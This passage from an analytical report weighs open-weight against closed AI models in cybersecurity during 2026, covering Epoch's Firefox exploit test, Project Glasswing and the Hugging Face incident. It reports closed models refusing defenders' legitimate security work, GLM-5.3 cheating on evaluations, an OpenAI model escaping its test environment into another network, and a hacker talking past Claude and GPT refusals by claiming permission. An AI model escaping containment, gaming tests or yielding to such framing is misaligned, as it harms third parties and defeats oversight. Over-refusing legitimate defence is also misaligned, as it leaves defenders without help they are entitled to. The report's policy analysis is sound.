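*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The count keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind within a month. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

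Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) derives its figure from the length of the tasks models can complete. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

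Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined results from several hacking tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

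Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote on 23 October in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the same organisation, that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before that date is late March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But people could download GLM-5.3 from the end of August, less than five months after the announcement. The shorter figure is the better measure of how long defenders had to prepare, since an attacker could start work as soon as the weights were public.

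Lambert's forecast of at least six months looks slightly too long. But he was counting from the day a capability exists inside a laboratory, so he would still be right if Anthropic had a working Mythos by the end of February, which is plausible. His upper figure of 18 months was far too long for hacking.

### GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made the model entirely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was already public, so another organisation with enough data and computing power could have attempted something similar. Withholding GLM-5.3 would therefore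 have been more likely to delay this capability than to prevent it.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they add that defenders can benefit from it too. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), compared with 56 (14 per cent) for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

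Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of an open model, but others reached similar conclusions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Lambert, who had reason to dispute Anthropic's account, wrote that "by all measures" it had crossed the threshold Mythos set. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test by the security company Irregular. The model carried out attacks with several stages but also broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Test scores may therefore overstate what it can do on tasks where it cannot cheat by finding the answer.

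### From a published fix to a working attack

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a task closer to a real attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied one part of the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. They used the web browser Firefox, whose source code is public. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, adds security fixes to this code before releasing the next version and describes them as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). Someone who recognises one of these as a security fix learns of a flaw that users' browsers still have.

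The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and only the information that was public the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and let it work without help for up to 48 hours. The goal was to build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without the visitor clicking on anything.

The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues do not treat these failures as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might succeed.

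GLM-5.3 needed more than the published fixes to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. It also needed a flaw that nobody had made public, and according to Cornelißen it found the same one in every attempt. Epoch told Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, two days before Epoch published its report. The researchers expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder.

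That repeated discovery is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that the two sides' automated searches overlap a great deal, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought they might. But it also shows the limits of a head start. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla had used the closed model to search its browser, including parts that older automated methods struggle to test. Unless the flaw entered the code later, that search missed it, yet a downloadable model could find it for about $1,000.

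Epoch meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, but it spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox. Six attacks at $1,000 each made up only about 6 per cent of this. The rest went on preliminary tests and on building a realistic, offline copy of the browser's environment. A criminal starting from nothing would probably spend more than the attacks alone cost but less than Epoch's total, and would need some of the skill that Epoch's staff used in the preparations.

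A working exploit is also only part of a crime. Lambert points out that the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it. Those visitors must be using a vulnerable version of Firefox, and their files must contain something worth stealing, such as saved passwords. The attacker must then use what they have stolen before the victims or their banks notice. These steps limit the damage, but criminals have managed them for years without AI.

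The experiment did more to weaken Lambert's argument about cost. He had expected the price of running such a model to keep it away from most attackers. Epoch rented GLM-5.3 from companies that host it, and each attack cost a tenth of what Lambert had guessed it would cost to run a Mythos-sized model for a day. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or intervened. If the hosts became stricter, an attacker could look for one with no rules. Lambert's notes to a podcast with Florian Brand, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), link to two companies that remove the refusals from open-weight models and sell access to them.

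Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can release them, release them faster, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly. To estimate how much this helps, suppose that fixes become public at random times, that each goes into the next release, and that an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. If a browser has a new release every T days and users install it at once, they are exposed for an average of (T − 2)²/2T days, which is about 12 days with a release every four weeks and 1.8 days with weekly releases.

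Slow installation undoes much of this gain. A user who installs each weekly update five days late is exposed for 6.5 days on average (3.5 + 5 − 2). The researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months. Keeping source code secret may not protect those products for long either, because AI is getting better at working out what changed in a program without it. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, but Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can.

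The study shows that an open-weight model can do most of the technical work of a serious attack. It did not test whether such models help attackers more than defenders, and Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance.

### The Hugging Face incident

Outsiders rarely learn which models the attackers and defenders used in a real attack. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is an exception, and it does not match the common assumption that attackers use open models and defenders use closed ones.

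*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, says that an AI model found unknown flaws by itself, left its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. The attack came accidentally from OpenAI, and the target was Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open-weight models. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face's defenders used the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models failed them.

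The letter's author describes a similar experience. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused his team's security requests, and Fable's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for flaws. A company under attack needs help with the material safeguards are designed to block, such as malicious code and stolen passwords. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an earlier letter from the same publisher, calls the incident a clear example of how open models make defence easier.

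The incident illustrates the dependence that worries Buterin, since the defenders could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission. But the closed models failed because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and a developer could fix that by verifying its customers in advance. Hugging Face also knows more about running open models than almost any other organisation, and a hospital in the same position would probably not have managed to set one up during an attack.

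Booz Allen sees the incident as a sign that AI can now attack autonomously. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes recent testing failures at the leading laboratories to badly built test environments, which security standards from several years ago could have prevented. Either way, keeping a model's weights secret did not stop it from harming outsiders.

Attackers had already used closed models deliberately. In June the research group OALABS described a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not very skilled and often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren recounts that the hacker got past each objection by saying more politely that he had permission.

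This case counts against Saxe's expectation that attackers would avoid closed models because developers monitor them. Published cases overrepresent closed models, since a downloaded model leaves its developer no records. This case is unusually good evidence because OALABS worked from a copy of the attacker's own files, which would have shown an open-weight model just as clearly. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a personal computer.

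### Black October

So many serious flaws became public in the second half of October that people began to speak of "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a flaw in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. It let an attacker take over a server without a password. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, credits the discovery to the security company Wiz, which used AI to send the software many unusual inputs until something failed.

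Corrected versions came out on 21 October, but by then attackers were already using the flaw. The British government took 32 of its services offline, mostly as a precaution while engineers installed the fix. Two weeks later, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem since 2024, and that a new version of the attack was severely damaging servers. If the maintainers knew, a better tool for finding flaws would not have helped them, because what they needed was somebody with the time and the mandate to fix this one.

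Another flaw affected GitLab, a system in which organisations store and manage their source code. It had been there since 2014 and received the highest possible severity score. GitLab had already repaired the service it runs itself, so customers of that service did not have to do anything, but every organisation that ran its own copy had to install the fix. This is awkward for supporters of d/acc, who generally prefer people to run their own systems. Running their own systems makes people less dependent on a supplier, but it also leaves thousands of separate patch gaps where there might have been one.

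*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists six further incidents from about the same week. They include a flaw in musl (a basic library used by many Linux systems), trouble at LiteLLM (which connects programs to language models), and a set of Linux flaws that somebody posted in the wrong group chat. At the end of the month, thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this the biggest cryptocurrency theft so far.

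To test the claim that AI now lets almost anyone exploit PHP2Shell, the security researcher James Pavur put an unpatched website online and offered bitcoin to anyone who could break in (*Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, 2026). One hacker succeeded and collected the prize, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. The flaw was therefore real, but one success is not evidence that novices could exploit it at will. The test may also have attracted too few people to settle the question, because it used only one website and a modest prize.

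The table sets out what is known about the models in each case, with Epoch's experiment for comparison.

| Case | Attackers' model | Defenders' model | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 companies, reported in June | Closed: Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Unknown | Break-ins and stolen data |
| Hugging Face, July | Closed: OpenAI model, by accident | Open: GLM-5.2 | Intrusion into a working network |
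| Epoch's Firefox test, autumn | Open: GLM-5.3 | None | None, as it was an experiment |
| PHP2Shell, October | Unknown | AI tool at Wiz, model unknown | Attacks on servers, services offline |
| Binance, October | Unknown | Unknown | Billions of dollars |

None of the real attacks in the table is known to have involved an open-weight model, but some may have, because the tools behind the two most serious October cases are unknown. Booz Allen also mentions that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. The model is not named, so it is unclear whether it was open-weight.

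If investigators ever link the Binance theft to an open model, it is large enough to be the kind of event that Scott Alexander expected to turn the public against such models. But the cryptocurrency industry suffered huge thefts long before AI could help, so the size of the loss is weak evidence that AI was involved.

### "Fine" or "borrowed time"

Shortly before Black October, Lambert had declared the April warnings mistaken. In a 6 October post, he noted that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month and that little seemed to have changed. He argued that even if somebody had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more attacks, but he thought this would have looked like an existing problem speeding up. He wrote that people who feared open weights had in effect predicted crippled infrastructure and were "set up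 to be wrong".

On 30 October he returned to the subject. He largely stood by what he had written, including his judgement that Wiblin and Anthropic had exaggerated, but he was now nervous about it and reminded readers that he is not a security expert. He withdrew the word "fine", or at least said he should have defined it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to AI safety writers who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. Reports that emergency security teams were under strain looked to him like "the system working".

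Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, looked at the same events a day earlier and was much less reassured. He agreed that there had been no major damage so far, but he thought this was because security researchers and hired testers, who report what they find, had carried out most of the important hacks. Testers had entered Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' products. He thought the world was living on "borrowed time" because criminals would sooner or later find an important flaw first. A week later, he reported the theft from Binance.

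Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree more about why the damage was limited than about what happened. Lambert thinks an attack needs many things to go well, which would mean that damage should stay moderate even as more criminals adopt the models. Mowshowitz thinks the amount of damage depended on who happened to find the flaws, in which case it could rise sharply even if AI improved no further.

This was probably more than luck because, as Saxe argues, defenders greatly outnumber attackers. But defenders could find most serious flaws first and still suffer a disaster from one that attackers found before them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were ten defenders for every attacker, all equally good at finding flaws, and the two sides together found 500 serious ones, attackers would be the first to find about 45 of them (500/11).

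Mowshowitz's prediction was the most accurate of the April predictions about flaws, which did appear in great numbers. Lambert replies that the chaos has so far been confined to the companies that run large digital services. The disaster Wiblin described has not happened, but Wiblin was talking about criminals getting Mythos in April. By the time they could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been working with Mythos for almost five months. Fasano and colleagues say that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. The calm in September may therefore show that the delay was useful, but it cannot show that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April.

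### What a few months can show

The period is also very short. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 63 days when Lambert wrote his reassessment. If open-weight models caused disasters at random, at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in 63 days would be about 13 per cent at one disaster a month and 84 per cent at one a year. The absence of disasters is therefore reasonable evidence against the monthly rate, but almost no evidence against the yearly one. Criminals also need time to learn new tools, so the first weeks are a poor guide to later ones.

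Some attacks from those weeks may still be secret. Researchers publish the flaws they find, but spies keep theirs secret and may stay inside a network for months. Companies do not always report break-ins, and the frauds that Saxe warned about need no software flaw, so they would not appear in any count of vulnerabilities. A rise in disclosed flaws is also hard to interpret, because it gives attackers more to work with until users install the fixes, but it also means that developers are repairing old mistakes. Lambert expects the number of disclosed flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

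We also can't observe how the same year would have gone without open weights. Wiz might have found PHP2Shell anyway, and the hacker who broke into 14 companies did not need an open model. But Hugging Face might have contained its intruder more slowly without GLM-5.2, and Epoch might not have found the Firefox flaw that Mozilla then fixed. Closed models were also improving over the same months, so even a clear rise or fall in crime would have had several possible causes.

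More analyses like the one OALABS did would help most. Investigators who recover an attacker's files can often see which models the attacker used and how much of the work the models did. If victims and police routinely published this information, researchers could at least compare attacks that used open-weight models with attacks that used closed ones. They would still need similar records from defenders, who rarely announce that an open-weight model found a flaw before anyone could exploit it.

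## Programmes that try to favour defenders

Investigators publish little about the models attackers use, but some companies that give defenders special help publish detailed figures. Developers have given chosen defenders early access to stronger models, and a few have delayed publishing weights. Other programmes distribute the protection widely without releasing the model.

### Two proposals from 2025

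In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI will make catastrophic attacks easier, but doubts that anyone can keep dangerous models from spreading indefinitely. A government that wants to control the best models has only a few enormous computing clusters to watch. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Toner writes that tasks that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone who owned land.

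Toner would therefore use the adaptation buffer to prepare. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting a capability before it appears. If open-weight models follow closed ones after five months, a forecast made four months before the closed model appears gives society nine months to prepare instead of five. Her examples of preparation include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and teaching power and water companies what to expect, though she says she is not an expert in these fields. She admits that this approach may fail if progress is very fast, or if somebody finds a way to make already published models much better at hacking. Z.ai did something close to the latter when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

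The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had a more specific plan for computer security, called differential access. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sorts hacking capabilities by risk. Developers would promote the least dangerous capabilities to everyone, control who gets riskier ones and give certain defenders priority, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few. Some defenders would get access at every level, so that they could prepare before attackers had the same tools. The developer would decide which level applies.

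In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall that they suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation in their 2025 report. All three organisations became partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing the following April.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it chose. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* counts 12 large technology firms among the launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco. The partners search their own code, while Anthropic searches open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers.

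According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

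Outsiders cannot check most of this, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

The open-source part is easier to check because Anthropic publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May and how many of those flaws maintainers had fixed. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

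| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed has doubled, but the number still waiting has tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and fixed about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic misses some fixes.

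In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them after early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the gap between this figure and Anthropic's total of 629 to different counting methods. VulnCheck counted the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix.

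Anthropic's count of fixes stood at 421 in September, when VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined it for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Maintainers fixed about 208 more in the next two months, slightly faster than over the summer, so the count does not support the claim that fixing has stalled.

VulnCheck's claim that the programme creates a lot of work for maintainers is better supported. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor.

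Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. But these firms have reviewed only 17 per cent of the total, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. More checking may help, since Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that tests every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports. Both searches averaged seven or eight reports per project, so the difference is not explained by Cornelißen sending each project fewer reports.

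VulnCheck also found that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally be a sign of success, since fixing flaws early is meant to prevent attackers from exploiting them.

The head start on GLM-5.3 ended when Z.ai published the model's weights in late August. By early September, maintainers had fixed 421 (1.6 per cent) of the 26,153 possible flaws that Anthropic had found in open-source software. Many of the rest were minor, duplicates or false alarms, and the partners had probably fixed far more in their own products. Even so, defenders used most of the head start in open-source software to find flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

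A comparison from Anthropic's May update helps to explain why. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source reports. Anthropic explains that the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Paid staff with authority over the code seem to have mattered more than access to the strongest model. This is a difficulty for supporters of both selective access and open weights, because neither approach provides staff to make the fixes.

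### One model, two levels of access

In June, Anthropic began selling one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone. Separate AI programs screen its traffic for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers, and pass these requests to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

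Anthropic can lift one safeguard and keep the others. It planned to let selected biologists use the model's full biological ability with the hacking safeguards still on, and to do the reverse for security teams. A developer that publishes weights cannot do this, because everyone who downloads them gets all of the model's abilities.

The arrangement depends on how well the safeguards hold. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the safeguards on any request, and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods entirely, and hopes to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people using them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply to have the safeguards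 adjusted, so defenders no longer need an invitation.

OpenAI was less selective from the start. According to IAPS, OpenAI's trusted-access scheme is open to vetted companies and to independent security professionals, and gives them different levels of access to models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI calls the approach "controlled acceleration". Ee and Kraprayoon think neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access into better defence at the organisations that need it most.

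Wider access also makes it more likely that somebody dangerous gets in. If one person in a million is bent on destroying civilisation, as Bostrom's figure has it, the chance that 200 organisations with 50 users each include such a person is about 1 per cent. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. With 200,000 organisations and five users in each, the chance would be about 63 per cent. Vetting lowers these chances, and theft and bribery raise them. Ordinary thieves are much more common than people who want to destroy civilisation, so a large scheme has to assume that some will get in and be able to detect them afterwards.

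In August Anthropic found a way to help more defenders without enlarging that group. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and send back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask it to write an exploit. This is safer than direct access, but a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. Someone who managed to scan another organisation's code, or a widely used open-source program, could give the results to GLM-5.3 and ask it to write the exploit. Anthropic therefore still needs to check who its customers are and whose code they submit.

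### Who is left out

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, which the original group mostly lacked. It chose them largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use a scarce resource, because one repair in a common operating system protects everyone who installs it. But a town's hospital or water company will never meet that standard, and no supplier can repair the mistakes they make when setting up their own networks.

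These places, which Ee and Kraprayoon call "trailing-edge organisations", have old equipment and little money for security. They have survived partly because human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap automated attacks remove that protection. A hospital given access to Mythos would also need people who can supervise the tool without disrupting patient care. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues that restricting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

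Poorer countries have even less access. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms, and the organisations added in June came from just over 15 countries. OpenAI proposes to extend its scheme to allied democracies, which would leave out much of the world's population. People elsewhere still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, as long as they install the update.

Volunteer maintainers receive more help with finding flaws than they can use. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that the team that handles security reports for much of the JavaScript ecosystem stopped work altogether from 17 September to 6 October. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work, and the team wanted to show other maintainers that it is acceptable to rest. September was still the team's busiest month so far, with 34 published flaws.

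Anthropic's remedy is a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it provides the money as Claude usage credits. TNW points out that these credits help only projects that already have people to run the model. The same amount in cash would pay 350 maintainers $100,000 each for a year.

### How long a delay helps

A developer that intends to publish its weights can first give defenders time to prepare. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open their models in stages, with each stage depending on evidence that the model is safe enough.

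How much this achieves depends on what rivals do. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could have helped people make weapons. DeepSeek published an open-weight model with few restrictions that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure whether a model could help people make weapons, but the example shows that one company's caution may achieve little.

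Suppose a developer holds back its weights for d months, while rivals publish equally dangerous models at random times, once every r months on average. Waiting then delays the capability's public release by an expected r × (1 − e^(−d/r)) months.

| Developer waits | A rival every 3 months | A rival every 6 months | A rival every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months gained | 0.9 months gained | 1.0 month gained |
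| 6 months | 2.6 months gained | 3.8 months gained | 4.7 months gained |
| 12 months | 2.9 months gained | 5.2 months gained | 7.6 months gained |

Briefly delaying a model's release gives society almost the full length of the delay as extra time, whatever rivals do, but a long delay is mostly wasted if rivals publish often. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all published strong models within months of each other in 2026. If a rival publishes a strong model every three months, a developer that waits a year loses a year of users and influence but gives society less than three extra months.

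Agreements help more than individual restraint. If half of those rivals accepted the same one-year delay, the others would together release a model only every six months, and the gain would rise from 2.9 to 5.2 months. The gain from the compulsory waiting period that Ngo favours would equal the full length of that period only if it bound every capable developer, including those in China.

How a developer uses a release delay matters as much as how long it lasts. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, about as long as maintainers take on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. But Z.ai set the time aside for safeguards, which proved easy to bypass. It would probably have been more useful to let defenders scan their software with the model during those two weeks.

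Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted delay to China's experience with Covid. Strict controls kept the disease out for about two years, but the country's vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA vaccines, and too few elderly people had taken them. When the controls ended, a great many people died.

### Spreading the protection instead

Instead of distributing a model, developers can distribute software that the model has helped to improve, which people can use without needing AI themselves. A company can use a closed model to find a flaw, then publish the fix for everyone. Engineers can use one to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, or to prove that a program meets its specification.

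Even a repair gives attackers information, as Epoch's Firefox experiment showed. Open-source projects traditionally share news of a flaw privately until everyone affected has a fix ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this works less well now because AI agents can turn small public clues into working exploits. Maintainers therefore need to write and release fixes faster, which again requires people.

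Some programmes pay for those people. Uren mentions Patch the Planet, an effort by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source security. The American health research agency ARPA-H is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building digital copies of hospital networks so that engineers can test repairs without risking patients.

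Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help defenders on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. Officials would decide which services to protect first, starting with essentials such as water and electricity. National laboratories and AI companies would then turn AI models into tools that those services can use, and engineers would install them on site. Governments could also promise in advance to buy tools that work, since security companies have little reason to serve small customers with no money.

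Nobody has yet shown that such a programme would be fast enough. Operation Warp Speed delivered a few products to people who mostly needed the same thing, whereas every waterworks has its own mix of old machines.

### Start-ups and the complaint about execution

Investors have also taken up defensive acceleration, usually under the name def/acc. Entrepreneur First, which brings people together to found start-ups, set up a programme for founders working on defensive technology. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who has advised the British government on AI, interprets the idea broadly. Moulange quotes him in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* as saying that "it's about building the infrastructure for the future where our values win".

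Buterin wants a world in which nobody wins outright. Clifford's definition of defensive acceleration would also cover a secret tool built for one government, as long as that government had the right values. It requires neither decentralisation nor open weights, so its supporters can favour strict control of dangerous models without contradicting themselves.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity, supports def/acc but complains that people rarely get past the slogan. He divides the work into choosing a field that matters, developing technologies that favour defence in that field, and making sure that defenders end up better off. He thinks people most often neglect the last part. Researchers announce that a new biological AI tool will speed up vaccines and publish the code, but do not check whether vaccine developers want it, can run it, or would find it better than what they already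 use. "The tool isn't the defence," he says. The same objection applies to open weights, because publishing a model makes it available to defenders but does not by itself make them safer.

Moulange is also stricter than most about what counts as defensive. He cites a RAND study that found five broad differences between attack and defence in biology, four of which favour the attacker. For example, one vial of a pathogen costs far less to make than billions of doses of vaccine. Tools that help both sides equally, such as software for designing proteins, therefore leave defenders at a disadvantage. He prefers technology that can show whether someone engineered a pathogen and which laboratory it came from, because it does not help attackers and may deter those who fear punishment.

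He recommends asking defenders what they need, giving them early versions of tools, and running randomised trials to measure how much the tools help. The large laboratory trial of 2025 measured how much AI helped novices. A similar trial with vaccine developers would measure how much it helps defenders. Most estimates of marginal risk have to rely on guesses about that benefit.

One advantage of start-ups is that customers stop paying for a tool that doesn't work. The start-up model suits software security, where companies already spend heavily, much better than pandemic defence. Moulange recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it and used the same technology for a shingles vaccine. Protections that mainly benefit poor people, or people in a pandemic that may never come, will need public money.

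### Who controls the gate

Buterin objects to selective access because whoever controls it gains power over everyone else and may turn out to be the threat. Events in June 2026 strongly supported this objection. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

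Anthropic later restored access, but foreign defenders had learned that a government they did not elect could remove their tools overnight. American defenders also lost the models, although the order was not aimed at them. A hospital running a downloaded model could not have lost it this way. Europe also got access to Mythos only after what TNW calls a standoff.

Some American writers want the government to play a larger role. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the administration should decide who gets full-strength hacking tools, and should log and audit their use. Audits would make abuse by users easier to catch, but would not protect anyone from abuse by the government. Preventing the spread of models altogether would require much more government power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation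 took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was also easier in one respect, because it could focus on enriched uranium.

Supporters of selective access reply that a gatekeeper's mistakes are easier to correct. Anthropic could restore access after the June order, but nobody can recall GLM-5.3. This reply is strong when the danger is a pandemic but weaker when it is domination, because a gatekeeper that gets far enough ahead may never have to give the power back.

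The programmes differ in how far they are open to each objection:

| Programme | Who decides who gets it | What attackers may gain |
|---|---|---|
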